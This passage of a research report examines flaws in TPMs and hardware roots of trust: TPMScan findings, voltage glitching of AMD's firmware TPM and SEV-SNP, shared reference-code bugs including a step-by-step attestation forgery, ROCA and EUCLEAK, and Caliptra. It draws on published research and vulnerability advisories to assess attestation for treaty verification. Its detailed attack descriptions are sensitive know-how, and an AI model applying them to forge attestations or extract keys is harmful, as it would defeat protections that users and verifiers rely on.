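Two smaller irregularities affected ECSchnorr, one in Intel's firmware and one in Nuvoton's. In Nuvoton 7.2.2.0, the first bit of k was always 1, which reveals too little for a practical attack with known methods. But this release had a Common Criteria certificate, and Svenda and colleagues argue that developers or evaluators should have noticed the irregularity. It may be a side effect of the release's fix for the timing leak, since a k that always begins with 1 has no leading zeros to reveal.

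The private keys showed no detectable bias in any of the 45 versions. Svenda and colleagues had expected this because the TPM 2.0 specification clearly defines how a TPM generates an elliptic-curve key. A more detailed specification can apparently make different makers' outputs more alike, but key generation still leaked information through its timing in TPMs from all three makers.

### Other differences between makers and versions

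The survey also measured how much TPMs differ in ordinary behaviour. All the versions with data on algorithms supported RSA, and 98% supported ECDSA, but only 72% supported ECSchnorr and 28% the longer SHA-384 hash. None of Infineon's TPMs offered ECSchnorr, so Infineon had one fewer scheme in which to make a mistake.

The shared specification did not fully produce common behaviour, which is its main purpose. Some TPMs did not match the revision they reported. For example, the ECSchnorr calculation changed in revision 1.33, but some Intel and Nuvoton firmware that reported revision 1.16 already used the new method. Two Nuvoton firmware versions produced ECDAA signatures that did not seem valid under any published revision.

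A difference that matters more for attestation is how the endorsement key, which shows that a TPM is genuine, is generated. A TPM can generate this key itself, or the factory can generate it on other equipment and load it into the chip. The specification allows both. Loading the key speeds up production but gives someone a chance to copy it before the chip leaves the factory. Svenda and colleagues compared statistical patterns in the keys and detected externally generated ones in Infineon TPMs and in one Nuvoton TPM, but found no sign of them in Intel's or AMD's firmware TPMs. ST's certification documents also describe generating keys outside the chip. A verifier that accepts TPMs from all these makers therefore relies on factory security much more for some chips than for others.

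TPMs from the same maker can also differ. Intel changed the way its TPMs generate RSA keys three times, and Infineon did so twice. AMD, ST and Nuvoton made no visible change. Intel's firmware 500.14 took almost ten times as long to produce an ECDSA signature as 500.10, which ran on a different family of processors. A review of 58 Common Criteria and 27 FIPS 140 public certification documents found no account of how makers had changed their cryptographic code after earlier vulnerabilities. At the time, neither scheme had certified Intel's or AMD's firmware TPMs, or any TPM based on Microsoft's Pluton processor.

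Pluton offers a small test of whether a shared security processor makes TPMs alike. Svenda and colleagues examined two AMD processors with Pluton, one running AMD's TPM firmware and the other Microsoft's. AMD's firmware took about 210 milliseconds for an AES encryption or decryption, against 26 for Microsoft's. But AMD's was faster at generating a 2,048-bit RSA key, taking 414 milliseconds against 2,129. Since AMD's firmware was slower at almost everything else, the researchers suspect that it generates RSA keys outside the Pluton processor, where the keys may have less protection. They could not confirm this from outside the chip. If they are right, two TPMs with the same security processor protect their keys differently because of the firmware.

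### Leaks reported in 2026

New leaks continue to appear in certified hardware. In May 2026, MITRE's *CVE-2026-6923* (2026) recorded a flaw in Nuvoton's NPCT7xx chips that lets someone with physical access extract a key for ECDH, a method for two parties to agree on a shared secret. The flaw affects all versions below 7.2.4.0, including the one that fixed the earlier timing leak. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-6923* (2026) credits Robin Muller and Roman Korkikian with finding it.

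Korkikian also teaches a session on extracting an ECDH key from a commercial TPM. This is probably the same attack, although the summary does not name the TPM's maker. According to Cyberedio's *Practical Side-Channel Key Extraction From a TPM*, the measuring equipment cost about $2,000, and the TPM had a certificate for resisting physical attack. The method measures power consumption instead of time and leaves no trace on the device.

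Constant-time code is therefore not a complete defence. It defeats many physical attacks as well as timing attacks. *Sleep Reveals the Nonce* (2026) observes that earlier physical attacks on ECDSA exploited weaknesses that constant-time code does not have, but it also describes another attack on ECDSA that uses power consumption.

The new Nuvoton flaw has a severity score of only 3.8 out of 10. The company's earlier timing leak has the same score in *CVE-2020-25082* (2021), an entry from INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute. The scores are low partly because the attacker needs physical access. That makes sense for a company worried about stolen laptops, but in a treaty, the party with a reason to cheat may own the machines and have years of undisturbed access to them.

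In August 2026, a timing leak in the TPM specification's own reference code became public. Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 RSA OAEP Timing Side-Channel Vulnerability* (2026) covers every revision up to version 184, from 2025, and describes a leak that occurs when a TPM uses its RSA keys to decrypt data. *TCG TPM 2.0 reference code found vulnerable to information leakage* (2026), from CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability disclosure, lists both Intel and AMD as affected. Unlike the 2019 leaks, which came from code that each maker had supplied for itself, this one affected both rivals because it was in code published with the standard.

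## The attack on AMD's firmware TPM

*TPM-FAIL* exposed signing keys one at a time, whereas *faulTPM* (Jacob, Werling and colleagues, 2023) extracted the entire stored state of AMD's firmware TPM with about $200 of equipment. No firmware update could fully repair the processors AMD had already sold.

Researchers from the Technical University of Berlin attacked the AMD Secure Processor, which runs the TPM software. The software itself was not at fault, and the TPM 2.0 specification does not cover the processor. The Secure Processor also signs attestation reports in AMD's server chips.

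### What AMD's firmware TPM depends on

The AMD Secure Processor, introduced in 2013, is a small Arm core on the same silicon as the main processor and serves as the chip's root of trust. It starts before the main cores and first runs code from ROM. This code loads a public key from a flash chip on the motherboard, hashes it and compares the result with a value in the ROM. If the two match, the Secure Processor uses the key to check the rest of its firmware, which is also on the flash chip. The TPM is one of the programs it then runs.

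AMD's firmware TPM keeps its permanent data on the same flash chip, where anyone who opens the computer can copy it. The TPM therefore encrypts the data with one key and uses another to detect changes. The Secure Processor computes both keys from a 128-bit secret that is different in every processor. A copy of the data is useless without the keys, but anyone who can run their own code on the Secure Processor can get them.

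AMD had stored the secret in a read-protected area of a cryptographic circuit. A design error in AMD's Zen 2 processors let the researchers work it out anyway. AMD corrected the error in the next generation, Zen 3, but the attack still worked. The Secure Processor's firmware has to calculate with the secret, so the researchers took the result of the first calculation and derived the keys from that.

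### How a voltage glitch defeats secure boot

A processor works reliably only within certain limits of voltage, temperature and clock speed. In fault injection, an attacker briefly pushes the processor outside those limits to make it miscalculate or skip an instruction. A voltage glitch does this with a very short drop in the supply voltage. If the drop coincides with a security check, the check may pass when it should fail. This can happen even when the code is correct, so a reviewer looking only for programming errors would not find the weakness.

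The researchers targeted the ROM's check of the public key. When a glitch made the check wrongly pass, the Secure Processor accepted their key as AMD's and ran firmware they had signed. Most glitches fail, but a failure requires only a restart, and the equipment can keep trying automatically.

Jacob and colleagues carried out the whole attack on a Lenovo laptop and on a desktop motherboard with two different processors, covering both Zen 2 and Zen 3. The parts cost about $195, more than half of it for test probes. With practice, the researchers needed two to three hours for a new machine.

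An attacker has to glitch each processor only once because its secret never changes. After that, copying the flash chip and decrypting the TPM's data takes about 15 minutes. The attacker could therefore extract the secret before a laptop reaches its buyer, then copy and decrypt the data later.

### The effect on disk encryption

BitLocker, the disk encryption in Windows, relies on the TPM alone by default. The TPM releases the disk key only if its registers show that the expected software has started. The researchers had the TPM's decrypted data, so they could unlock the disk without passing this check.

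Users can also set a PIN. Normally the TPM protects even a short PIN by limiting guesses, in Windows to one every ten minutes after 32 failures. BitLocker also uses the PIN in the encryption itself, so an attacker who has extracted the TPM's state must still guess it, but can now do so on a graphics card at about 1,000 guesses a second. Jacob and colleagues estimated the times as follows, allowing for people's tendency to choose predictable PINs and passwords:

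| PIN or password | With the TPM's guess limit | After extraction of the TPM's state |
|---|---|---|
| 4 digits | 3.5 days | 0.5 seconds |
| 10 digits | 7.3 months | 33 seconds |
| 10 characters | 41 years | 34 minutes |
| 20 characters | 1.3 million years | 2.1 years |

systemd-cryptenroll, a Linux tool, left the checking of the PIN entirely to the TPM. With the TPM's state extracted, its PIN gave no protection at all.

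Jacob and colleagues consider AMD's firmware TPM harder to attack than a discrete TPM in BitLocker's default setting, because listening to the wires of a discrete TPM is easier than glitching a processor. They prefer discrete TPMs for keys that should never leave the TPM, a category that includes attestation keys. The researchers demonstrated their attack on encrypted disks, but the complete state of a TPM should also include the seed of its endorsement hierarchy. Anyone with that seed could recreate the keys that prove the TPM is genuine, and then vouch for false reports signed in ordinary software.

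### What AMD could and could not repair

In Tom's Hardware's *AMD TPM Exploit*, AMD said that physical attacks were "typically outside the scope of processor architecture security mitigations", and that it was developing new hardware protections for future products. In August 2023, it published a bulletin on the flaw (CVE-2023-20589), *fTPM Voltage Fault Injection*, which lists PC processors from Zen 1 to Zen 3 as affected, including some sold under the newer Ryzen 6000 and 7000 names. AMD rated the severity as high, while Tenable's *CVE-2023-20589* (2023) scores it 6.8 out of 10, or medium.

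The bulletin offers no firmware patch. AMD thought that computers with a separate security controller might be able to block the attack, and recommended that PC makers look into it.

According to Jacob and colleagues, an effective fix needs new hardware or a new ROM, so it could come only in a later generation of chips. AMD could change how the TPM calculates its storage keys, but an attacker with control of the Secure Processor could study the new method and repeat the calculation. An earlier flaw in the firmware TPM's own code was much easier to fix, and AMD did so with an update.

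PIN protection on AMD machines came under attack again in November 2026. *AMD and Winbond vulnerabilities let attackers brute-force BitLocker PINs* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that new flaws cut the maximum time to guess a six-digit PIN from 19 years to 20 days. With a million possible PINs, that means going from one guess every ten minutes to one every 1.7 seconds. AMD computers probably need new firmware, but machines with the affected Winbond flash chips would need new hardware.

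### The same processor in data centres

AMD's EPYC server processors also contain the Secure Processor, which supports Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV) on these chips. SEV encrypts the memory of each virtual machine so that the cloud operator cannot read it. The Secure Processor manages the encryption keys and signs the attestation reports that customers use to check that their virtual machine is running on a genuine, protected AMD chip.

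The Berlin group had glitched these server chips first. *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (Buhren and Krachenfels, 2021) describes successful attacks on Zen 1, Zen 2 and Zen 3 EPYC processors, using a $30 microcontroller and a $12 flash chip programmer. Once the group had tuned the equipment to a processor, roughly one attempt in 500 to 800 succeeded. Each attempt took about three seconds, and success took an average of 13.5 to 46.5 minutes.

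An attacker who controls the Secure Processor can load altered firmware that decrypts customers' memory. The attacker can also extract the keys that sign attestation reports. These keys can come from any SEV-capable chip, including one bought for the purpose, and the attacker can use them against customers of a data centre they have never entered.

AMD had tried to limit the damage from stolen keys. Its latest version of SEV, SEV-SNP, ties the signing key to the firmware's security version number, v. In simplified form, with only one piece of firmware, the ROM starts from a root secret s₂₅₅ in the chip's fuses and hashes it 255 − v times to get the secret for version v. Each step down is therefore one hash:

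sᵥ₋₁ = h(sᵥ)

Firmware with version number 3 receives s₃. It can hash this to get s₂, but it can't reverse the hash to get s₄. A customer who insists on version 4 is therefore safe from keys stolen through a bug in version 3. The glitch defeats this scheme because the attacker signs the firmware and so chooses its version number. Firmware numbered 255 receives the root secret, from which the attacker can calculate the keys for every version.

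Buhren and Krachenfels suggest using a hash of the firmware, as DICE does, instead of its version number, so that a verifier would reject any keys the altered firmware received. But every update, even a harmless one, would then change the chip's keys.

A treaty body could reduce the risk from chips bought elsewhere by keeping a register of the chips in each data centre and rejecting reports from unregistered chips. This would not stop an operator from extracting the keys from its own registered chips.

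### Attacks in 2025 and 2026

AMD's 2023 response depended on attackers needing long physical access. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) have since broken SEV-SNP with software alone, extracting the root secret from a Zen 3 (Milan) EPYC processor. They combined an old flaw in how the chip checks encrypted firmware with a new one in its fuses, which the chip protected against reading but not writing. The attacker must be able to replace the server's firmware, as a data-centre operator can. The extracted secret lets the attacker forge reports for any firmware version, even one AMD has not released.

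AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) describes the first flaw as a "legacy attack" that the company had mitigated in 2021. Shen and Qin found that an operator can still reinstall the old firmware, because AMD cannot change the ROM. Until their work, the version-dependent keys limited the problem, since a server running old firmware could produce only old keys. The fuse flaw removes that protection. Shen and Qin quote AMD as replying that no action seemed necessary because the attack depends on the earlier one. That reply is unconvincing, since the earlier flaw can still be exploited on these chips and the 2021 fix works only while the root secret stays secret.

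Several other attacks exploit the connections between the Secure Processor and the rest of the chip. SEV-SNP keeps a table in main memory that records who owns each block of memory, and the Secure Processor must set it up correctly. In October 2025, AMD disclosed that an administrator could write to the table during set-up. Thomas-Krenn's *Safety instructions for AMD-SB-3020* lists Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5 server processors as affected.

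Three attacks from 2026 interfere with the Secure Processor's access to memory:

- **Fabricked** changes how the chip routes data internally. It needs no physical access and always succeeds, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections*. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* attributes the flaw to a missing check in the Secure Processor's firmware on some Zen 5 products.
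- **Staleus** makes the Secure Processor work with out-of-date data. XCA's *Staleus* (2026) describes how an attacker can then read and change a protected virtual machine that has passed attestation. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* confirms that the problem affects fourth- and fifth-generation EPYC chips.
- **Mior** redirects the Secure Processor's reads and writes to a device under the attacker's control. The attacker can then forge valid attestation reports, as XCA's *Mior* (2026) explains.

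AMD (2026) also disclosed in May that a missing lock on certain registers might let an administrator run code on the Secure Processor, and supplied firmware updates.

AMD has done more about physical attacks. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes an attack that requires physical access and affects server chips from Zen 3 to Zen 5. AMD still considers such attacks outside the scope of SEV-SNP's protections, but it began issuing firmware mitigations in November 2025. The update for Milan left the bootloader's version number unchanged, so a verifier can't use that number to tell whether the fix is installed. *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* (Amir, 2026) reports that AMD is building protection into the back of its silicon. The chip pictured is a Versal Gen 2, which belongs to a separate line from the EPYC and Ryzen processors.

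### Whether a common root of trust would have helped

The TPM 2.0 specification lets each maker choose the underlying processor. Intel's firmware TPM accepts the same commands as AMD's and runs on a comparable security processor, but Intel had added circuits that detect glitches. Jacob and colleagues did not test how well those circuits work. A verifier could not learn from a signed quote whether a TPM had them. Security certification might have drawn attention to the difference, but AMD's firmware TPM had no certificate when Svenda and colleagues checked.

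A common design could have supplied better ROM code. Buhren and Krachenfels recommend checking important conditions twice, choosing values for "pass" and "fail" that differ in many bits, and counting steps to detect skipped ones. Specialists could write such defences once for every chipmaker, and Caliptra's code includes some. But these defences only make a successful glitch less likely, and Buhren and Krachenfels caution that no model covers all possible faults. Caliptra's use of DICE would also have made keys taken by altered firmware much less useful, provided the glitch did not expose the chip's original secret.

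Resistance to glitches, like resistance to leakage, depends on the hardware around the shared block, including the motherboard. On the EPYC machines, a voltage regulator outside the processor supplied the Secure Processor and accepted the researchers' commands. Authenticating these commands would not be enough to prevent glitches, because an attacker could replace the regulator. If the regulator were moved onto the chip, an attacker could still cause faults with electromagnetic pulses, which require no physical contact.

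Glitch sensors can help, and Nvidia has patented a detector in which circuits on separate power supplies monitor one another. But a sensor that misses some shapes of glitch gives only partial protection. Each chipmaker also has to fit the sensor to its own power supplies, so a common design that requires one may not make it equally good in every chip.

A shared block might not have prevented Fabricked or Mior either. If AMD had added one for start-up and attestation but left its own processor in charge of the memory table, the same routing attacks could still have exposed the virtual machines. The block would have signed an accurate report of the firmware even though the protection the customer relied on had failed.

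## Flaws in code that many TPMs share

The glitch attack on AMD's firmware TPM affected only AMD's products because no other company builds the AMD Secure Processor. But the TPM software that runs on that processor uses the Trusted Computing Group's reference code, which Intel and several other makers also use. Researchers published flaws in that code in 2023, 2025 and 2026, and each flaw affected more than one maker.

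Code also spreads through suppliers. Infineon puts its closed-source cryptographic library on chips that it sells to makers of laptops, identity cards and security keys. Two flaws in that library, ROCA and EUCLEAK, reached products whose brand names did not show that they shared a supplier.

### The 2023 flaws in parameter decryption

Windows 11 requires a TPM, so a virtual machine that runs it needs a virtual TPM. The French security company Quarkslab thought an attacker inside a virtual machine might be able to use the virtual TPM to break out into the host. Its researchers examined the TPM code and found two errors in one function, CVE-2023-1017 and CVE-2023-1018.

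Software can encrypt the first parameter of some TPM commands, which hides it from anyone listening on the wires. The parameter starts with a two-byte number giving the length of the encrypted data. The function reads this length, checks it, and decrypts that many bytes in place. It made two mistakes:

- **CVE-2023-1018, a read.** The function did not check that the command contained any parameters. If the command stopped early, the TPM took the length from the two bytes beyond its end.
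- **CVE-2023-1017, a write.** If the parameter area is B bytes long, the length field takes up two of them and at most B − 2 bytes of data can follow. The function accepted any length up to B, so it could decrypt, and therefore overwrite, two bytes past the end of the command.

Quarkslab's test command for the out-of-bounds write was 4,096 bytes long, the usual maximum. Its parameter area was 4,069 bytes, with a two-byte length field followed by 4,067 bytes of data. The length field contained 4,069, which passed the length check, so the TPM wrote two bytes past the end of the parameter area. The reference code already had a routine for safely reading a two-byte number, but this function used a shortcut that lacked the routine's check.

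What those two bytes damage depends on where each maker stores incoming commands, and the reference code leaves that to the maker:

| TPM | Where it stores a command | What a read or write past the end reaches |
|---|---|---|
| VMware Workstation | A buffer of 65,536 bytes, not cleared between commands | Spare space in the buffer; a read can pick up part of the previous command |
| Microsoft Hyper-V | A fixed variable of 4,096 bytes, with unused space set to zero | A write can hit whatever the program stores next; a read finds only zeros |
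| SWTPM, used with the QEMU emulator | A block of 4,104 bytes, allocated as the program runs | A write can hit the memory after the block |

The test command made at least some discrete TPMs stop responding until someone restarted the computer. Quarkslab confirmed the flaw in a Nuvoton TPM with firmware 1.3.0.1.

Opinions on the severity differed. Microsoft rated the impact on its Azure servers as low because its engineers had found no reliable way to take control by overwriting two bytes. CERT/CC's *TCG TPM2.0 implementations vulnerable to memory corruption* warned that an attacker might run code inside the TPM, where the rest of the computer may not detect it. Quarkslab did not demonstrate such an attack on a TPM, but its researchers had earlier taken over Google's Titan M security chip by overwriting a single byte.

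Infineon and ST told Quarkslab that their TPMs were unaffected. Nuvoton at first replied that its current firmware was unaffected, then published an advisory for its NPCT65x chips three months later. Outsiders could do little to check these statements, because the few hardware TPM updates that Quarkslab tried to analyse were encrypted. Quarkslab expected most hardware makers to be affected.

Keeping the flaws secret until makers had fixes was hard because so many companies needed to know. Quarkslab reported them to VMware and Microsoft on 24 November 2022. On 1 December, a fix appeared in the public source code of Google's Chromium OS. By 2 December, CERT/CC had given more than 1,600 companies access to the report, up from 43 the day before. On 5 December, details appeared on the public bug tracker of a Chinese Linux distribution, which removed them on request. The agreed publication date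 remained 28 February 2023. Microsoft issued its Windows fix in March, and Quarkslab expected VMware's in April. Anyone who had noticed the early fix or the leak had about three months in which most affected TPMs were still vulnerable.

### The 2025 flaw and how long its fix took

Another missing check became public two years later. TPMs can authenticate a message with an HMAC, a short code computed from the message and a secret key. In the reference code, the function CryptHmacSign handles a data structure whose first field identifies its signature type. According to the Trusted Computing Group's errata, the function did not check that this field specified an HMAC. An attacker could send inconsistent parameters to make the TPM read far beyond the command it had received.

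The Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Library Out-of-Bound Read Vulnerability* (2025) puts the limit of the out-of-bounds read at 65,535 bytes. An ordinary program could use the flaw, CVE-2025-2884, to expose data held in the TPM or make it stop working. The advisory lists revisions 1.38, 1.59 and 1.83 of the reference code as affected, and credits an outside researcher.

The correction to the reference code is one comparison. Its path into products took much longer:

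| Date | Organisation | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 11 September 2024 | AMD | Gives computer makers the first fixed firmware for its own TPM |
| 19 May 2025 | AMD | Gives them the first fix for Pluton TPMs on AMD processors |
| 10 June 2025 | Trusted Computing Group, CERT/CC | Publish the flaw and the correction |
| 10 June 2025 | Intel | Publishes its advisory and announces firmware updates |
| By 13 June 2025 | libtpms, sponsored by IBM | Patches its virtual TPM library |
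| 23 June 2025 | Proxmox | Publishes an advisory for its virtualisation software, which uses libtpms |
| 7 July 2025 | AMD | Releases the last fix in its bulletin, for an embedded processor |
| 14 October 2025 | Microsoft | Fixes Windows |
| By 30 October 2025 | Infineon | Has updates for all the TPM families it lists as affected |
| 11 August 2026 | Siemens | Still lists no fixed version for 9 of 24 affected products |

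The AMD dates come from AMD's *TPM Reference Implementation*, the Windows date from Rapid7's *Microsoft Windows* (2025), and the Siemens figures from *CVE-2025-2884 (GCVE-0-2025-2884)* (2025) by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident centre. Siemens makes industrial computers that contain TPMs and says it plans no fix for some of them.

AMD released its first fix nine months before the flaw was made public, so the company must have learned of it privately. Twenty-three months after that fix, some Siemens customers still had no fix. Dates differed even within a single processor. For the Ryzen 7000 desktop chip, a fix for AMD's own TPM was available from September 2024, but the fix for the chip's Pluton TPM came on 30 May 2025.

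These dates are when a maker released a fix, and owners got it later. AMD sends firmware to computer and motherboard makers, which then have to build and distribute their own updates. Tom's Hardware's *AMD partners roll out new BIOS updates to patch TPM vulnerability* reports that with some manufacturers, users cannot go back to an older version after installing the fix. This inconveniences users whose computers misbehave after the update, but it helps a verifier because an operator cannot reinstall the flawed version.

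The consequences again differed between makers. Intel's *TPM 2.0* (2025) describes the effect on Intel's implementation as a temporary denial of service, whereas AMD warned that an attacker might read sensitive data from its TPM. CERT/CC lists Infineon and Qualcomm as affected too, and Microchip and Samsung as unaffected. ST published a bulletin explaining why the flaw did not affect its TPMs.

Infineon had said that its TPMs were not affected by the 2023 flaws. The most likely explanation is that Infineon uses some parts of the reference code and has replaced others. A buyer who concluded from the 2023 episode that Infineon wrote all its own code would have been wrong, and had no way to check.

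To check whether TPMs had been patched against this one flaw, a verifier would have needed many lists of firmware versions. Intel (2025) gives 22 minimum firmware versions for different chipsets and processors, and Infineon gives four for its product families. A treaty body that wanted to exclude every vulnerable TPM would also have had to decide what to do about machines whose owners cannot repair them.

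### A 2026 flaw that forges attestations

The flaws of 2023 and 2025 were memory-handling errors that affected attestation indirectly. In August 2026, the Trusted Computing Group disclosed a flaw that lets an attacker forge attestation directly. It affects every revision of the reference code up to version 184.

A verifier trusts a TPM's signed reports only if it knows that the signing key is inside a TPM. A certificate authority therefore asks the TPM for proof before certifying the key. The TPM identifies each key by its Name, a hash of the key's public half and attributes, and can sign a statement that it protects the key with that Name. A TPM can also load the public half of a key whose private half is elsewhere. Such a key is called an external object, and the TPM should never sign this statement for one.

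According to the Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Improper Object Slot Reuse* (2026), an attacker with administrator rights can make it do so:

1. The attacker creates a key pair in ordinary software and loads the public half into the TPM's first memory slot.
2. The attacker tells the TPM to remove it. The TPM marks the slot as free but does not erase the contents.
3. The attacker starts a hash calculation, which the TPM stores in the same slot.
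4. The attacker asks the TPM to certify the contents of the slot. The TPM doesn't check that they are a key, finds the old Name, and signs.

The attacker now has a genuine TPM's signature on a false statement. The attacker can use it to get a certificate for a key that no TPM protects, and then sign any register values with that key. A data-centre operator could do this without the thousands of timed signatures that *TPM-FAIL* needed or the voltage glitches that *faulTPM* used.

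The flaw, CVE-2026-6726, may be as old as TPM 2.0, since the corrections cover the Trusted Computing Group's revision 1.16, from October 2014. The main fix to the removal step adds one line that erases the slot. Developers of libtpms had made an equivalent fix years earlier, under the identifier CVE-2021-3746. Their statement to CERT/CC explains that they treated the flaw as a problem in their own library, and the reference code stayed vulnerable. Both the reference code and the libtpms fix were public, but nobody connected them in time to protect AMD's and Intel's customers.

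Liran Perez and Zecharye Galitzky of Intel found the flaw. CERT/CC notified AMD and other makers on 20 April 2026, and AMD's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Reference Code Errata* dates the first fixed firmware to 8 May. Some Pluton fixes followed only in August. The day after publication, CERT/CC's list of 37 organisations marked AMD and Intel as affected, four as unaffected, and the other 31, including Nvidia, Infineon, Nuvoton and Qualcomm, as unknown.

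A common standard did make one defence easier. The TPM's signed statement contains both the key's Name and a "qualified name", which also depends on the keys above that key in the hierarchy. The two names are identical for an external object but differ for a key that the TPM protects. A certificate authority that uses the newer protocol recommended by the Trusted Computing Group can compare them and refuse to certify a key if they match. The same check works for every maker's TPM, including those that will never receive an update. If each maker had made a different mistake, the certificate authority would have needed a different defence for each.

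The group also added a way to prove that a TPM has the repair. The certificate authority encrypts a challenge with a new label, "IDENTITY2", which only repaired TPMs accept, so it need not rely on the operator's word that the update was installed. The Trusted Computing Group's *Extended VRT0010-11 Guidance* (2026) warns, however, that protection against reinstalling old firmware differs between TPMs. It recommends checking as often as practical instead of trusting a TPM permanently after one update.

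### The timing leak in RSA decryption

The reference code's timing leak, published the same day, also threatens attestation, but takes longer to exploit. When a TPM decrypts a message with RSA under the padding scheme OAEP, the result should begin with a zero byte. The reference code rejected any other result before doing the remaining work. This allows Manger's attack, in which an attacker sends altered versions of an encrypted message and learns from the response time whether each one decrypts to a result beginning with a zero byte. Each response narrows the range of possible messages.

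The attack needs roughly one decryption for each bit of the padded message, so a verifier can defeat it by setting a deadline. In the Trusted Computing Group's example, a TPM takes 100 milliseconds per decryption and the verifier allows 100 seconds for a reply. The attacker has time for only 1,000 decryptions, less than half of the roughly 2,048 required. This defense works only if the verifier knows how fast each TPM model decrypts.

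For the longer term, the Trusted Computing Group advises verifiers to stop trusting RSA endorsement keys and use elliptic-curve ones. That removes this leak but might expose operators with the older Nuvoton firmware to another. Elliptic-curve endorsement keys depend on ECDH, and Nuvoton's NPCT7xx chips with that firmware can leak ECDH keys to someone with physical access.

Standard builds of libtpms do not have the timing leak because they use the widely reviewed OpenSSL library for RSA. The Trusted Computing Group's correction reduces the leak but does not remove it, and the group may in future use a cryptographic library for all such work. Makers would then share a different piece of code, which more people examine, but a flaw in it would affect even more systems.

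### ROCA and Infineon's closed library

The reference code leaves most cryptography to the makers. Infineon wrote a cryptographic library for its security chips and used it in many product lines, including TPMs. The chips went through Common Criteria and FIPS 140-2 certification, but the public could not read the library's code.

In *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (2017), Nemec, Sys and colleagues showed that its RSA keys were weak. Petr Svenda, who later led the TPMScan survey, was one of the researchers. An RSA public key contains a number N = pq, where p and q are secret primes, and its security depends on nobody being able to find them. Infineon's library did not choose primes freely. To save time, it built them in the form

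p = k·M + (65537ᵃ mod M)

Here M is the product of the first n primes (n is 126 for a common 2,048-bit key), and only k and a are random. This form guarantees that no small prime divides p, so the chip discards fewer candidates, but it also leaves far fewer possible primes.

The pattern is visible in the public key. Dividing 65,537 by 11 leaves a remainder of 10, and dividing any of its powers by 11 leaves either 1 or 10. Since p and q both have this form, N also leaves 1 or 10, while an ordinary RSA key could leave any remainder from 1 to 10. Combining similar tests for other small primes identifies an affected key almost with certainty.

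To factor N, the researchers used a method that Don Coppersmith published in 1996. It finds p quickly if you already know the remainder when p is divided by a sufficiently large number. They replaced M with a smaller divisor of M, chosen so that powers of 65,537 leave relatively few different remainders, and tried each remainder in turn. For a 2,048-bit key, there were about 2³⁴ remainders to try. They estimated that this would take at most about 140 years on one processor core, and that renting computers to share the work would cost $20,000 to $40,000. A 1,024-bit key would take at most 97 days and cost $40 to $80.

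Affected chips had been on sale since at least 2012. They were in TPMs in laptops from several brands, in security keys and in about 750,000 Estonian identity cards. The researchers told Infineon about the flaw in February 2017 and published their findings in October. The Estonian government suspended the cards' certificates in November. After updating a TPM's firmware, owners also had to replace the RSA keys it had already generated.

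### EUCLEAK and 14 years of certification

Infineon's library had another flaw, which remained after the repairs that followed ROCA. *EUCLEAK* (2024), by Thomas Roche of the French company NinjaLab, showed that the flaw leaks information about the secret number k in ECDSA signatures.

In *TPM-FAIL*, the leak came from multiplying a point on the curve by k. Infineon's library leaked at a later step, when it computed k⁻¹ to produce the second half of the signature. It used the extended Euclidean algorithm, a sequence of divisions that depends on its inputs, and the time spent on the steps varied with k. Roche held a probe close to the chip, recorded its electromagnetic emissions during signing, and used them to recover the private key.

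Roche demonstrated the attack on the YubiKey 5, a security key for logging in to online accounts. The attack required opening the device, a few minutes of measurements and about €10,000 of equipment. He then showed that the flaw extended to Infineon's TPMs. As far as Roche knew, every existing version of the library was vulnerable. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the levels with the most demanding vulnerability analysis.

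Yubico had replaced Infineon's library with its own in YubiKey firmware 5.7, but nobody can update the firmware on keys already sold.

### Whether openness led to earlier discovery

Reuse spread the reference code's flaw among competitors and the Infineon library's flaw from one supplier to many customers. A data centre that bought servers from three brands for variety could still have had the same Infineon library in all of them. Anyone could read the reference code, but only Infineon, its evaluators and others with its permission could read the library.

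If openness alone led to quick discovery, flaws in the reference code should have had shorter lives. They did not:

| Flaw | Code | Present since at least | Published | How researchers found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2023-1017 and 1018 | Open | March 2017 | February 2023 | Examining TPM code |
| CVE-2025-2884 | Open | 2016 | June 2025 | Not disclosed |
| CVE-2026-6726 | Open | October 2014 | August 2026 | Not disclosed |
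| ROCA | Closed | 2012 | October 2017 | Analysing public keys |
| EUCLEAK | Closed | 2010 | September 2024 | Measuring a chip's emissions |

The flaws in open code lasted from about six years to almost twelve, and those in closed code lasted about five and fourteen years. Quarkslab could have examined the public code for years before it had a reason to, which came with Windows 11. The closed code had expert readers too, since evaluators at certification laboratories can see source code.

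Five cases cannot settle the matter. Most of the starting dates are the earliest anyone has confirmed, so the true lifetimes may be longer. A missing length check in source code is also easier to spot than a faint signal from a chip. A fair comparison would need flaws of similar difficulty and some measure of how many people had looked for them. Most importantly, the table contains only flaws that someone found and published. Closed libraries may hold more that nobody has found, in which case the comparison makes them look better than they are.

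Openness made a clearer difference after a flaw was discovered. SUSE, a Linux company, identified libtpms as affected within days of CERT/CC's notice in 2022, without needing a statement from the libtpms developers. The Trusted Computing Group could publish the corrected lines of code for anyone to check. With ROCA, owners could test their public keys, but only because the flaw happened to leave a detectable pattern in them. EUCLEAK left no such pattern, so owners of Infineon chips depended on the company to tell them which products were affected and whether a fix worked.

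Sharing code also gave competitors a reason to look for each other's flaws. Intel's researchers found both 2026 flaws in code that Intel itself used, and AMD's customers received the fixes too.

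## Caliptra and what each chipmaker still builds

TPM makers decide how much of the published reference code to keep, and buyers rarely find out how much that is. Caliptra's founders (AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia) wanted every chipmaker to use the same code and the same circuit. They began the project within the Open Compute Project (OCP), a group through which data-centre companies share hardware designs, and released it as open source in October 2022. That December, CHIPS Alliance (2022) announced that Caliptra had joined it.

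The Caliptra specification (CHIPS Alliance, 2024) explains that the project publishes an implementation as well as a document to help chipmakers avoid "pitfalls and common mistakes" and to stop the industry splitting into many versions. For the same reasons, chipmakers must adopt the RTL and firmware as they are. The founders also kept the design small so that rivals could agree on it. It consists mainly of a simple processor core, cryptographic circuits and protected storage for keys, and takes up about a quarter of a square millimetre on a modern chip.

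The rule covers only that block, and the chipmaker designs everything around it.

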